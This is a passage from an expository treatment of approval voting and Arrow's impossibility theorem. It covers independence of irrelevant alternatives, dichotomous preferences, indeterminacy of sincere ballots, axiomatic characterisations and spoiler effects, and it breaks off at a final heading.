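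IIA still fails if the rule passes every candidate whom more than half the voters approve and fails the rest. Suppose one of three voters approves only A and the other two approve both A and B. Both candidates pass, A with three approvals and B with two. If one of the voters who approved both now approves neither, A still passes with two approvals, but B fails with one. The result changes from a tie to A ranking above B, although that voter is indifferent between them both times and the other two ballots are unchanged.

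The usual proof of Arrow's theorem isn't available here, so Maniquet and Mongin derive their contradictions from the two-level limit on the result. If A is above B, every other candidate must be level with one of them. With this limit, weak Pareto and IIA imply Pareto indifference. If everyone approves A and B but not C, weak Pareto puts both A and B above C, so A and B tie on the upper level. IIA extends the tie to every profile in which all voters are indifferent between A and B. Neutrality then follows as before.

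The main step shows that a group which prevails over indifferent voters also prevails if those voters turn against it. Suppose A comes above B when everyone in a group G prefers A, the voters in O prefer B, and all others are indifferent. Then some of the indifferent voters, S, come to prefer B. To see that A still comes above B, consider two profiles of approvals:

| | G | O | S | Everyone else |
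|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | A, C | B | B, C | nobody |
| Profile 2 | A, C | B | C | nobody |

In profile 1, the voters split over C and B as they originally did over A and B. By neutrality C is above B, so C is on the upper level and B on the lower. If A is on the upper level, then A is above B even though S now prefers B, as we wanted to show. If A is on the lower level, then C is above A. Every voter ranks C against A the same way in profile 2, so C is also above A there. In profile 2 every voter also ranks A against B as they did before S changed sides, so A is above B. C, A and B are then on three levels, which the rule forbids. Ordinary approval voting allows three levels in profile 2, so the argument would fail here.

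It follows that G prevails even if everyone outside it objects, and by neutrality it prevails for every pair. We can shrink any group of two or more voters that prevails for every pair by splitting it into G₁ and G₂. Suppose G₁ approves only A, G₂ approves A and C, and everyone outside the group approves only B. The whole group prefers A to B, so A is on the upper level and B is on the lower. If C is on the upper level, it is above B although only G₂ prefers C to B, so G₂ prevails for every pair. If C is on the lower level, A is above it although only G₁ prefers A to C, so G₁ prevails for every pair. We can repeat this until one voter remains.

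That voter has more power than Arrow's dictator. In Arrow's theorem, when the dictator is indifferent between two candidates, other voters may decide their order. Here the two candidates must tie, so the collective ranking is identical to that voter's.

The proof depends on voters being free to approve more than one candidate. If each voter must approve exactly one, a rule without a dictator can satisfy IIA and weak Pareto even when the result has two levels. In Maniquet and Mongin's example, a candidate ranks on top if everyone approves that candidate, and otherwise all candidates tie.

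### Picking winners is different

An ordinary approval election divides the candidates into winners and losers. Ju observes that we can treat any rule that picks winners as generating a two-level collective ranking. Doing so assumes that the group is indifferent among all the losers. In the table with two voters, C wins after the change and A and B lose, but this result doesn't imply that A and B are equally good. IIA fails in that example only if we count A and B as tied.

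Maniquet and Mongin conclude that their impossibility theorem has no analogue for rules that only pick winners. A group that chooses C can still rank A above B, just as a person who picks one dish from a menu may still prefer some of the other dishes to the rest. The theorem does apply to a body that must sort candidates into two classes and treats those in the same class as tied, such as a panel that declares applicants in the same class equally qualified. An election avoids the problem if officials publish the approval totals, because candidates can then be ranked on as many levels as necessary.

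### How common are two-level preferences?

If the rankings are meant to describe what voters think, the argument that approval voting meets Arrow's conditions depends on voters being indifferent among the candidates within each class. The political scientist Richard Niemi showed in 1984 that approval voting loses several attractive properties after small departures from such dichotomous preferences. Brams and colleagues replied to a later version of this criticism in 1988 that much of the work on approval voting doesn't assume dichotomous preferences, but the argument about Arrow's conditions does.

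Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *Dichotomous Preferences*, tested the assumption on three surveys in which people both approved and rated the same candidates or parties. The surveys covered 1,069 people in Grenoble during the 2017 French presidential election, 937 at a 2019 state election in Graz, Austria, and 1,365 in an online experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. They found that strictly dichotomous preferences were "virtually absent". The test is strict, since people in Grenoble marked their ratings on a continuous line, and someone who is indifferent between two candidates may still put the marks slightly apart.

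A person passes their more lenient test if that person's ratings vary less within the approved and disapproved groups than between them. By their main measure of variation, 68 percent of people passed in Grenoble, 51 percent in Graz and 55 percent in the 2022 experiment. The results depend heavily on the measure. With another, the shares fell to about 49, 6 and 35 percent.

Barbaro and Kurella also ran a test that needs only ratings, so they could include 212,729 people surveyed after 172 elections in 54 countries. They estimated how many clusters best fitted each person's ratings. Two clusters fitted best for 57.4 percent of people in the average election, and three for about a quarter. This favours two levels over three as a rough description, but the method can't return fewer than two clusters, and people may still have clear preferences within a cluster. In the three smaller surveys,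 only 32 to 47 percent of people had ratings that fell strongly into two clusters.

Inada's result requires voters to have exactly two levels of preference, and coming close isn't enough. Suppose Condorcet's three voters, who rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for their first, second and third choices. Each voter nearly has two levels and might well approve their top two. If they all do, every candidate gets two approvals and the three tie, but the majorities in the voters' actual preferences still form a cycle. The cycle remains if the 9 is raised to 9.99, and disappears only when the voters are exactly indifferent between their top two.

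Exact indifference is rare in elections with many candidates. It is more plausible when people care about a single yes-or-no question, as when colleagues choose a meeting time and each is either free or busy. This evidence is irrelevant if we take the ballots, rather than the voters' preferences, as the input, because an approval ballot records only two levels whatever the voter thinks.

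## Why is approval voting hard to test when voters have fuller preferences?

Brams and Fishburn proved that under approval voting, a voter whose preferences have exactly two levels has only one admissible ballot, which is to approve every candidate in the upper level. A ballot is admissible if no other ballot would turn out at least as well for the voter whatever everyone else did, and better in at least one case. They also proved that a voter whose ranking has three or more levels has several admissible ballots. Such a voter has to decide how far down the ranking to approve, and the ranking alone doesn't determine that.

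### Several sincere ballots for one ranking

Suppose a voter ranks m candidates without ties. If a sincere ballot approves a candidate, it also approves everyone the voter ranks higher, so it consists of the voter's top k candidates. If we exclude ballots that approve everybody or nobody, k can be any number from 1 to m − 1. The voter therefore has m − 1 sincere ballots, or nine if there are ten candidates. With n such voters, there are (m − 1)ⁿ ways to combine their sincere ballots.

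When a voter strictly ranks three candidates, the sincere ballots are also the admissible ones. With four, a voter who ranks them ABCD may have a reason to approve A and C but not B. Brams and Fishburn describe a case in which every other voter is indifferent between A and B, and also between C and D. Approving A and C then helps A against B if that pair is ahead, and helps C against D if the other pair is ahead. In *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* (2005), Brams and Sanver set such cases aside because they consider them rare.

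Arrow's framework doesn't account for a voter's choice among sincere ballots. Depending on that choice, the same profile of rankings can lead to several collective rankings, so approval voting isn't a social welfare function on rankings. Until we say more about the ballots, it neither meets nor violates Arrow's conditions. The same difficulty arises with a classical theorem on strategic voting, which implicitly assumes that each ranking has exactly one sincere ballot, as Endriss points out in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots*.

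### Nine voters and three possible winners

Suppose four voters rank the candidates ABC, three rank them BCA and two rank them CBA. All nine vote sincerely, so each approves either their first choice or their top two.

| Who approves two candidates | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Everybody | 4 | 9 | 5 | B |
| Only the BCA voters | 4 | 3 | 5 | C |

Each voter's ranking is the same in every row. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2. A loses head to head to both B and C, and five of the nine voters rank A last, yet A wins in the first row.

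These outcomes aren't equally easy to produce. Each of the nine voters has two sincere ballots, so there are 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations. B wins outright in 441 of them, C in seven and A in four, and the other 60 are ties. If each voter tossed a coin to decide whether to approve a second candidate, B would win outright about 86 percent of the time. Real voters don't choose at random, though, and if most of them approve only their favourite, A's chances are much better.

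### Indeterminacy or responsiveness?

The mathematicians Donald Saari and Jill Van Newenhizen thought this feature serious enough to disqualify approval voting as a reform. In *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* (1988), they call a method completely indeterminate if there is some profile of rankings from which sincere voters can produce every possible collective ranking without ties. The nine voters above can produce only four of the six such rankings, but with twice as many voters in each group, all six are possible.

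The general proof starts from a profile with the same number of voters for each possible ranking. With three candidates, six voters are enough. If each voter approves only their favourite, every candidate gets two approvals. Each candidate is also the second choice of two voters, and gains zero, one or two more approvals depending on how many of those voters also approve their second choice. The candidates' totals can therefore be 4, 3 and 2 in any order.

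Saari and Van Newenhizen also proved that approval voting can be completely indeterminate for profiles that aren't perfectly balanced like this one. Whichever candidate we choose as the majority's preference in each pair, there is a profile with exactly those majorities for which this happens. In some of these profiles, the majorities form a consistent ranking from best to worst and the plurality result agrees with it, yet approval voting could still produce any ranking. They concluded that a Condorcet winner could win an approval election "only by accident".

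The proofs cover any method that gives voters a choice of how to count their own rankings. Examples include cumulative voting, in which voters divide a fixed number of votes as they wish, and a Borda count that lets voters leave candidates off their lists. The indeterminacy in these profiles persists under small changes in the number of voters with each ranking. But the theorems concern which results are possible, and Saari and Van Newenhizen acknowledged that finding the likely ones would take a probability model.

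Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, accepted that the same rankings can lead to different winners and argued that this is a virtue. They thought voters who feel differently about the candidates should be able to vote differently, even if they rank them alike. The ballots can then reflect cardinal utilities, which they thought would lead to better choices. They also said data from a recent election showed that the Borda count, which Saari and Van Newenhizen favoured, is highly vulnerable to strategic voters.

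Weber advises voters to approve every candidate whose utility is above their average across the candidates. Suppose all nine voters follow this advice and have a utility of 10 for their first choice and 0 for their last. Each voter then approves their second choice if its utility is above 5.

| Utility of the second choice | Total utility of A, B and C | Approval winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 40, 36, 23 | A |
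| 9 for everyone | 40, 84, 47 | B |
| 9 for the BCA voters, 1 for the others | 40, 36, 47 | C |
| 4.9 for everyone | 40, 59.4, 34.7 | A |

In the first three rows, approval voting elects the candidate with the largest total utility, although the rankings never change. Anyone who accepts adding utilities across people, which Arrow did not, can count this in favour of responsiveness. In the last row, B has by far the largest total, but A wins because every voter's second choice falls just short of the approval threshold. If the 4.9 became 5.1, B would win with nine approvals, yet the much larger change from 1 to 4.9 doesn't affect the ballots at all.

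Saari and Van Newenhizen replied in *Is approval voting an ‘unmitigated evil’?* (1988) that the region of indeterminacy includes most profiles. They also objected that minor fluctuations in voters' decisions can change the result, and that small maverick groups could determine the winner. They suggested renaming the method the "Unsophisticated Voter System".

The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about why two people with the same ranking cast different ballots. If one values the second choice more than the other does, the ballots contain information that the rankings lack. If they only have different ideas of what "approve" means, or have seen different polls, a change in the winner may have nothing to do with the candidates' merits. Both explanations are plausible, and the ballots alone can't distinguish them.

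### Three ways to run a test

Whether approval voting meets a criterion can depend on what we assume about the ballots. We can take the ballots as given, allow every sincere ballot, or assume that voters choose their ballots in a particular way. The answer varies even for three of the most familiar criteria. The majority criterion requires a candidate to win if more than half the voters rank that candidate first. The Condorcet criterion requires the Condorcet winner to win if there is one. The Pareto criterion forbids electing a candidate, even in a tie, if every voter prefers the same other candidate.

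Approval voting passes all three criteria if we take the ballots as given and treat each as a complete two-level ranking. A candidate who is the only one approved on more than half the ballots has more approvals than any rival can get. The other two criteria hold for the same reasons as when voters' preferences have only two levels.

This is a lenient test, because plurality voting passes it too. If we treat a vote for A as indifference among all the other candidates, the plurality winner beats every rival in pairwise comparisons of the ballots. Yet with the nine voters above, plurality elects A, the last choice of a majority. If voters have fuller preferences, passing the test on ballots is little evidence that a method serves them well.

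If all sincere ballots are allowed, the test depends on voters' rankings again. To see whether a candidate x can win, Brams and Sanver give x the most favourable sincere ballots possible. Voters who rank x last approve only their favourite, and everyone else approves x and all the candidates they prefer to x. If x doesn't win or tie for first with these ballots, it can't with any other sincere ballots.

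Voters who prefer x to a rival y approve x and not y, while those who rank y first and x last approve y and not x. All the others approve both or neither. So y keeps x from winning exactly when more voters rank y first and x last than prefer x to y. Among the nine voters, three rank B first and A last, but four prefer A to B. Two rank C first and A last, but four prefer A to C, so neither B nor C keeps A from winning.

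A Condorcet winner always passes this check, since a majority prefers that candidate to any rival. Passing means that the candidate can win, but not that they are sure to, as the nine voters show. A candidate with a majority of first places can also win but is not sure to. If five voters rank the candidates ABC and four rank them BCA, A wins by 5 to 4 when everyone approves one candidate, but B wins with nine approvals when everyone approves two.

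Approval voting comes closer to guaranteeing the Pareto criterion. If everyone prefers x to y, any sincere ballot that approves y also approves x, so y can never get more approvals than x, but the two can tie. In one of Brams and Sanver's examples, three voters rank four candidates ABCD, two rank them BCAD and two rank them DBCA. Everyone prefers B to C, but if all seven approve both, B and C share first place. Such a tie also violates Arrow's weak Pareto, which requires B to come out above C. The test does exclude some candidates. D can't win, because three voters rank A first and D last and only two prefer D to A.

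It doesn't exclude many. Brams and Sanver prove that the possible approval winners include the winner under each scoring rule, meaning any rule that awards fixed points for each place, as plurality and Borda do. The possible winners can also include candidates whom no scoring rule would elect, such as C in the nine-voter case. If a first place is worth one point, a second place s points and a last place nothing, with s between 0 and 1, C gets 2 + 3s points, which is always less than B's 3 + 6s.

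The same freedom can help a Condorcet winner. Suppose six voters rank the candidates ABC, four BAC, four BCA and three CAB. A is the Condorcet winner, but B wins whether everyone must vote for exactly one candidate or exactly two. Under approval voting, A wins with 13 approvals to B's 8 if the BAC and CAB voters approve two candidates and the others approve one. More generally, Brams and Fishburn reported that among single-round methods that don't ask voters to rank the candidates, only approval voting guarantees that some combination of sincere, admissible ballots will elect a Condorcet winner.

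The remaining option is to assume a rule for how voters choose their ballots. If that rule uses only their rankings, the winner depends only on rankings, but we may no longer be testing approval voting. If everyone approves only their favourite, for instance, approval voting becomes plurality voting. Weber's rule also uses utilities, so we can test approval voting under that rule only on profiles of utilities.

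Under Weber's rule, approval voting fails the majority and Condorcet criteria. Suppose five voters have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C, and four have 0, 10 and 1. A is the first choice of a majority and the Condorcet winner, but B wins by nine approvals to five. A defender could reply that B's total utility is 85 and A's is 50. Approval voting fails the Pareto criterion only through ties, as when every voter has utilities of 10, 9 and 0 and approves both A and B.

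| Criterion | Ballots taken as given | All sincere ballots allowed | Voters approve above their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Passes | The majority's favourite can win but may lose | Fails |
| Condorcet | Passes | The Condorcet winner can win but may lose | Fails |
| Pareto | Passes | A candidate everyone likes less than another can tie but never win alone | A candidate everyone likes less than another can tie but never win alone |

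If every voter has exactly two levels of preference and casts the one admissible ballot, approval voting passes every test in all three columns. Whether it satisfies IIA also depends on what we hold fixed.

### What models of voters have found

A different model can change the results in the last column. Brams and Sanver show that if voters with complete information coordinate until no group could gain by changing its sincere ballots, only a Condorcet winner can win outright. Researchers can also use models to estimate how often a method fails, not just whether it can fail. Brams and Fishburn summarised simulations from the 1970s in which voters had strict rankings and voted sincerely. Approval voting elected Condorcet winners about as often as other methods without ranked ballots, or more often.

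Lehtinen (2008, *European Journal of Political Economy*) used a different standard, measuring how often the candidate with the largest total utility won simulated elections. Approval voting did well under every assumption about voters' behaviour that he tried. The finding is useful because it doesn't depend on one account of how people choose their ballots, but it assumes that utilities can be added across people.

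Brams and Fishburn also report a study in which Kiewiet applied two models to the 1968 US presidential election. He used a survey in which people rated their feelings towards Richard Nixon, Hubert Humphrey and George Wallace on a 100-degree "thermometer". In one model, he combined these ratings with people's reported votes to estimate whom they would find acceptable. In the other, he assumed that voters knew Wallace couldn't win and so would approve only one of the two main candidates.

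| | Nixon | Humphrey | Wallace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals based on acceptability | 69.8% | 60.8% | 21.3% |
| Approvals based on strategy | 53.4% | 46.6% | 21.3% |

Nixon wins in both models, leading Humphrey by nine points in one and about seven in the other, and he is also the Condorcet winner according to Kiewiet's figures. The choice of model hardly matters here, but it would matter much more in a contest like the nine-voter one, where two extra approvals for B can change the winner.

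### Why published verdicts disagree

Good sources can give apparently contradictory answers about whether approval voting meets the Condorcet criterion. Brams and Fishburn proved in 1978 that it always elects a Condorcet winner when all voters have two-level preferences. Saari and Van Newenhizen proved in 1988 that sincere voters with strict rankings may elect someone else. Brams and Sanver proved that the Condorcet winner is always a possible winner. All three results are correct, but a table that only records "yes" or "no" leaves out the assumptions that make them compatible.

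Nurmi (1981), in *On the Properties of Voting Systems*, compares simple majority rule, the Borda count, approval voting and a method called maximin on properties that include Pareto optimality and manipulability. For such a comparison to be fair, every method must be judged using the same information about voters' preferences. If we judge the Borda count by voters' full rankings but approval voting only by its ballots, approval voting looks better merely because we have ignored preferences its ballots can't express.

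### Characterisations that mention only ballots

Some of the best-known theorems about approval voting avoid the question of preferences altogether. Nathan (2023), in *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting*, presents a characterisation that goes back to Fishburn in 1978. It concerns rules that take a collection of approval ballots, without regard to who cast them, and return one or more winners. Approval voting is the only such rule that satisfies three conditions:

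- Faithfulness: if there is only one ballot, the winners are the candidates approved on it.
- Consistency: if two groups of voters have some winners in common when we count them separately, exactly those candidates win when we count the groups together.
- Cancellation: if all candidates have the same number of approvals, they all tie.

Fishburn also assumed neutrality, but Alós-Ferrer showed in 2006 that the proof doesn't need it.

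The conditions first imply that only the approval totals matter. Let P and Q be two collections of ballots with the same totals. For each ballot in P, let P′ contain the opposite ballot, which approves exactly the candidates the original leaves out. In P and P′ together, every candidate has the same total, so by cancellation they all tie. The same is true of Q and P′ together. Now count P, P′ and Q as one election. If we group P with P′, every candidate wins in that group, so by consistency the winners of the whole election are the winners of Q. If we group Q with P′ instead, they are the winners of P, so P and Q have the same winners.

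We can therefore replace any collection of ballots with a simpler one that has the same totals. In one row of the nine-voter table, A, B and C have 4, 3 and 5 approvals. Three ballots approving all three candidates, one approving A and C, and one approving only C give the same totals. By faithfulness, each of these ballots alone elects the candidates it approves. C is the only candidate on all five, so by consistency C wins. This works for any totals, and the candidates on every ballot are always those with the most approvals.

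Cancellation rules out splitting each voter's single vote among the candidates they approve. Suppose one voter approves A and another approves B and C. Each candidate has one approval, so all three must tie, but splitting the second voter's vote would give B and C half a vote each, and A would win alone. Brandl and Peters replace cancellation with a condition on elections with two ballots. If no candidate is approved on both ballots, every candidate approved on either one ties for first. All eight of their characterisations use consistency, and the other conditions they consider include strategyproofness and independence of cloned candidates.

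These theorems give a strong reason to count approval ballots in the usual way, but no reason to think that the ballots represent voters well. Faithfulness, for example, only requires the result to match a lone voter's ballot. If that voter ranks the candidates ABC and approves A and B, the rule must declare a tie between A and B, even though the voter prefers A. In the nine-voter case, the theorems support A, B or C depending on which ballots are cast, and they don't determine which ballots the voters should cast.

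*Approval voting without ballot restrictions* notes that this literature typically assumes a two-level format for voters' opinions before considering how to combine them. These theorems cover only ballots with two labels, so they leave open whether voters should have more to choose from.

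## Can a losing candidate change the result under approval voting?

If a losing candidate withdraws after an approval election and officials ignore the marks beside that name, the winner stays the same because every other candidate keeps the same total. If the candidate withdraws before the election, voters may fill in their ballots differently, which can change the winner. Whether approval voting satisfies IIA is a separate question. It does if we compare ballots, but not if we compare the preferences behind them.

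### Changed opinions and changed candidates

IIA concerns changes in voters' opinions while the candidates stay the same. A different condition, which we can call candidate-removal independence, requires that the winner not change when a losing candidate withdraws.

A rule can satisfy IIA without satisfying candidate-removal independence, and vice versa. In the Borda example where 45 percent of voters rank the candidates ACB and 55 percent rank them BAC, A wins. If C withdraws and we keep the original points, A still wins. The Borda count with the original points always satisfies candidate-removal independence, since deleting a loser from a finished ranking doesn't change who is first. But it fails IIA, because voters' opinions of C can affect whether A or B ranks higher. If we instead recount the points with only A and B in the rankings, B wins by 55 percent to 45. Opinions of C no longer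 affect the choice between A and B, but a loser's withdrawal has changed the winner.

Arrow's original version of IIA says that if voters rank the members of a set S of available candidates the same way in two profiles, the group must choose the same members of S in both. He also assumed that the group chooses the members of S ranked highest in a single collective ranking of all the candidates, and this assumption excludes the recount.

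In his example of the candidate who dies, Arrow wrote that the choice among the surviving candidates, S, "should be independent of the preferences of individuals for candidates not in S". He then restated this by comparing two sets of rankings that agree about the survivors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says his reason for doing so is unclear, since a death may leave only one set of rankings and IIA compares two.

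Bengt Hansson claimed in 1973 that Arrow had confused IIA with another condition. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives?*, agreed that the example doesn't illustrate IIA as Arrow defined it, and credited both Hansson and Charles Plott with noticing this. But Blin saw a way to defend the example. If the preferences people state depend on who is running, then changing the candidates also changes the profile, and IIA becomes relevant. He first called this argument roundabout, but then took it seriously because tactical voters do adjust to the list of candidates.

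The Encyclopedia cites a 1991 paper by Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman for the opposite view, that Arrow wasn't confused. At least one reading of the example does fit IIA. On this reading, the death determines which candidates are available, and the two profiles differ only in how voters had ranked the candidate who died. Suppose everybody had ranked that candidate first in one profile and last in the other. Arrow's sentence then requires the same survivor to win in both cases, as IIA does. But because the candidate dies in both cases, the example read this way doesn't show whether the death itself may change the winner.

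### If the ballots stay the same

Approval voting satisfies both conditions if we take the ballots as given. The gap between A's total and B's depends only on the marks beside those two names, so approval voting meets IIA for grades. Deleting C's name from every ballot removes only C's approvals, so it also meets candidate-removal independence. Candidate-removal independence would fail if each voter instead had one vote to divide equally among the candidates they approve. Suppose one voter approves A and C, and another approves only B. B wins with one vote to half a vote each for A and C, but if we delete C, A and B tie.

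In Arrow's story of the dead candidate, the voters have already voted, so it is reasonable to treat the ballots as fixed. This is less reasonable if voters learn of a withdrawal before they vote. If C withdraws from a three-candidate race, a ballot approving A and B approves everyone left and has no effect, even if the voter much prefers A. *Three Unique Virtues of Approval Voting* (Horn 2024) describes a voter who approves three of six candidates and then finds that the other three have quit. Going to the polls to approve everyone who remains would seem "a completely wasted vote".

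### A candidate whom nobody approves

Suppose five voters approve every candidate whose utility is above their own average, as Weber advises. Three of them value A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, and the other two value them at 4, 10 and 3. If C doesn't run, the first three voters have an average of 8 and approve only A. The other two have an average of 7 and approve only B, so A wins by 3 to 2.

If C runs, the average of the first three voters falls to about 5.3. That is below the 6 they give B, so they now approve both A and B. The average of the other two falls to about 5.7, and they still approve only B. B wins by 5 to 3. C gets no approvals but has changed the winner, even though nobody has changed their opinion of A or B.

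The result can also change while the same three candidates stay in the race. If the first three voters value C at 5 instead of 0, their average is 7 and they approve only A.

| | The three voters approve | The two voters approve | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C doesn't run | A | B | 3 | 2 | not running |
| C runs, and the three voters value C at 0 | A, B | B | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| C runs, and the three voters value C at 5 | A | B | 3 | 2 | 0 |

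All five voters rank C last whenever C runs, so their rankings are the same in the last two rows. The only difference is the utility c that the three voters give C. They approve B when 6 > (16 + c)/3, or c < 2, so raising c from 1.9 to 2.1 changes the winner from B to A.

It isn't obvious whether A or B should win. A is the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers A to B, but each has a total utility of 38, so adding up utilities gives no reason to prefer either. The problem is that the result depends on a candidate whom everybody ranks last.

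C also shows that two definitions of a "spoiler" can give opposite results. Maskin defines spoilers by changes in rankings, as when Rubio's rise from the bottom of some voters' lists costs Kasich the election. Under plurality voting, a candidate whom everyone ranks last gets no votes, which has the same effect as withdrawing. Under Weber's rule, a candidate ranked last can still change which other candidates voters approve. C changes the winner here because the three voters value C so little. If they came to value C at 7, and so ranked C above B, they would approve only A, and A would win as if C weren't running. Judged by changes in rankings, C's rise would have cost B the election. But if a spoiler is a candidate whose removal changes the winner, C was a spoiler only while ranked last, when its presence cost A the election.

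### Why it is hard for voters to avoid this

Other rules besides Weber's also make approvals depend on who is running. A voter who ranks the candidates ABC and always casts an admissible ballot, in Brams and Fishburn's sense, approves only the preferred candidate in a two-candidate race, and either A alone or both A and B in the three-candidate race. If the voter approves A alone and A withdraws, the voter has to start approving B to have a say between B and C. If the voter approves A and B and C withdraws, the voter has to stop approving B to have a say between A and B.

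This means that the winner for the whole electorate may have to change too. Suppose that of 20 voters, five rank the candidates ABC, eight rank them BCA and seven rank them CAB. In two-candidate races, A beats B by 12 to 8, B beats C by 13 to 7, and C beats A by 15 to 5. Suppose also that when all three run, voters with the same ranking cast the same sincere ballot, approving either their first choice or their top two. A then gets 5 or 12 approvals, B gets 8 or 13, and C gets 7 or 15. No two of these six numbers are equal, so one candidate always wins outright. Whichever candidate wins, the withdrawal of one of the losers changes the winner. If A wins and B withdraws, C beats A. If B wins and C withdraws, A beats B. If C wins and A withdraws, B beats C.

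The argument applies not just to approval voting but to any method that amounts to majority voting when there are two candidates and that picks a single winner from these 20 voters' ballots. Approval voting is an exception only if some voters approve both of the last two candidates, or neither, although they prefer one of them. Voters would do that if they graded every candidate against a fixed standard and kept to it even when it no longer distinguished between the remaining candidates.

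### When rankings determine the ballots

Suppose that voters' rankings determine their ballots. Everyone might approve only their favourite, for instance, or their top two. The approval totals then rank the candidates, so the procedure turns every profile of rankings into a collective ranking. It is therefore a social welfare function that satisfies unrestricted domain and social ordering, and Arrow's theorem applies. With three or more candidates, it must fail IIA, weak Pareto or non-dictatorship.

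Arrow's theorem doesn't settle which of the three it fails. Sincere ballots can violate weak Pareto through ties, as we have seen, and a supporter of approval voting might accept such ties as a small price for keeping IIA. A theorem that the economist Robert Wilson proved in 1972 rules out this compromise. As Tanaka (2003), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*, states it, there is a dictator or an inverse dictator for any social welfare function that satisfies unrestricted domain, IIA and non-imposition and isn't null. The terms mean the following:

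- A null rule declares all the candidates tied, whatever the voters prefer.
- An inverse dictator is a voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always reverses.
- Non-imposition means that the voters' preferences matter for every pair. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) describes Wilson's version, which he called citizens' sovereignty, as requiring that no candidate finish strictly above another in every possible profile.

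Wilson's theorem doesn't assume weak Pareto, so dropping that condition doesn't help. *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle* shows that Wilson's theorem and Arrow's are essentially the same result. Given a suitable domain, a rule with IIA and non-imposition must be null, respect every unanimous strict preference, or reverse every one of them. If it respects them, it has a dictator by Arrow's theorem. If it reverses them, reversing every collective ranking gives a rule that respects them. That rule has a dictator, who is an inverse dictator under the original rule.

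Now suppose that a procedure for getting from rankings to approval totals is anonymous and neutral, meaning that it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. It satisfies non-imposition, because if A always finished above B, we could swap their names and conclude that B always finished above A. It also has no dictator. If voter 1 were a dictator, A would finish above B whenever voter 1 preferred A and voter 2 preferred B. If these two voters swapped rankings, B would have to finish above A because voter 1 would now prefer B, but anonymity requires the result to stay the same. The same swap rules out an inverse dictator. So unless the procedure always produces a complete tie, it must violate IIA.

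Two voters who approve their top two candidates are enough to show the failure.

| Both voters rank the candidates | Approvals for A | Approvals for B | Approvals for C | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 2 | 2 | 0 | Tie |
| A C B | 2 | 0 | 2 | A is ahead |

Both voters prefer A to B in both rows, so IIA requires the result between A and B to be the same in both. But when C rises from last place to second, B loses both approvals. IIA also fails if voters approve only their favourite. If one voter ranks the candidates ABC and the other BAC, A and B tie with one approval each. If the second voter switches to CBA, that voter still prefers B to A, but A now has one approval and B has none.

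We could check a fixed cut-off, such as the top two or the top three, with examples like these alone. Wilson's theorem also covers voters who react to one another, for example by reading polls, working out which candidates have a chance, and approving accordingly. As long as everyone's rankings together determine everyone's ballots, and the procedure treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, it is still an anonymous and neutral social welfare function, so it cannot satisfy IIA however voters use the polls.

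A defender of approval voting can object to the assumption that rankings determine ballots. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, hold that rankings and approvals are "fundamentally different" kinds of information and that neither can be derived from the other. If so, the combination of approval voting and an assumption about voters' behaviour fails IIA, and real voters may not fit that assumption. The objection is fair, but approval voting still doesn't satisfy IIA for preferences. If rankings don't determine ballots, the same rankings can put A ahead of B in one election and B ahead of A in the next, as happened with the nine voters who could elect any of three candidates. Voters' rankings of A against B therefore still don't determine the collective ranking of the two. Voters who use utilities to choose their ballots need separate treatment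 because their procedure starts from utility functions.

### Horn's defence of approval voting

Horn argues that approval voting doesn't violate IIA, and he concludes from the other properties he attributes to it that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. He distinguishes a ballot that tells voters to mark all the candidates they at least minimally approve of, and no others, from one that tells them to mark as many as they like. His argument assumes the first ballot and voters who follow its instruction. If such a voter comes to approve of one more candidate, their marks for the other candidates stay the same, so those candidates keep their order relative to one another.

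This is correct as a claim about approvals, and it amounts to IIA for grades, but it doesn't establish IIA for rankings. Suppose two obedient voters rank the candidates ABC and find both A and B acceptable, so that A and B tie. If both voters then decide that B falls just below their minimum, A leads by two approvals to none, although they still prefer A to B as they did before. IIA for rankings forbids this change, even though the voters changed only their opinion of B and C had nothing to do with it. If voters judge each candidate separately, Horn can reasonably say that no irrelevant candidate has interfered, and that Arrow's condition fails only because a ranking leaves out how good the voters think B is.

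Horn also discusses changes in the list of candidates, which he treats as a different condition from Arrow's. One version requires a voter who approves or disapproves of a candidate on one list to do the same on any longer or shorter list. He concedes that approval voting violates this condition but denies that the voters are irrational. In his example, a foreign power seizes a parent and two children and offers three options: kill both children, kill one, or send the whole family home to the near-poverty they lived in before. The parent approves only the last. If the captors then also offer to send the family home and keep them in comfort, the parent may sensibly approve that and stop approving the return to near-poverty.

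The example is persuasive about the parent, but it weakens Horn's argument about IIA. It treats approval as relative to the other options, so approvals can change even when the list of options doesn't. Suppose the offer of comfort was there from the start, but the parent first thought it was a trap and ranked it last. When the parent comes to believe the offer, the approval moves from poverty to comfort. Poverty was ahead of losing a child by one approval to none, and now the two are tied, although the parent's preference between them is just as strong. Horn's claim about IIA requires approvals to be independent of the other options, but his defence of changing them requires approvals to be relative.

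It also matters little for an election whether the voters who change their approvals are rational. The five voters above all respond sensibly to C, and together they replace A with B. In a note, Horn reports political scientist Jack Nagel's warning that someone could exploit this by adding or removing alternatives, and Horn doesn't deny the danger. B's supporters could recruit C to run, and they would want C to be so bad that nobody would approve of him or her. Horn also argues that a single approval vote on all the options removes the power to influence the result by setting the order of votes. Even if he is right, whoever decides which options appear on the ballot keeps some power. Blin observed that under other voting methods, parties already negotiate to keep third candidates out of two-party contests.

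Polls would make this trick less likely to work, because Weber's rule is for voters who have no idea how others will vote. If the three voters who like A best knew that C had no chance, they would have good reason to ignore C and approve only A, and A would win by 3 to 2 as before. A recruit is more likely to change the result if voters think the recruit could win, or if they judge each candidate against the rest of the list without thinking about tactics.

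### Do approvals shift in practice?

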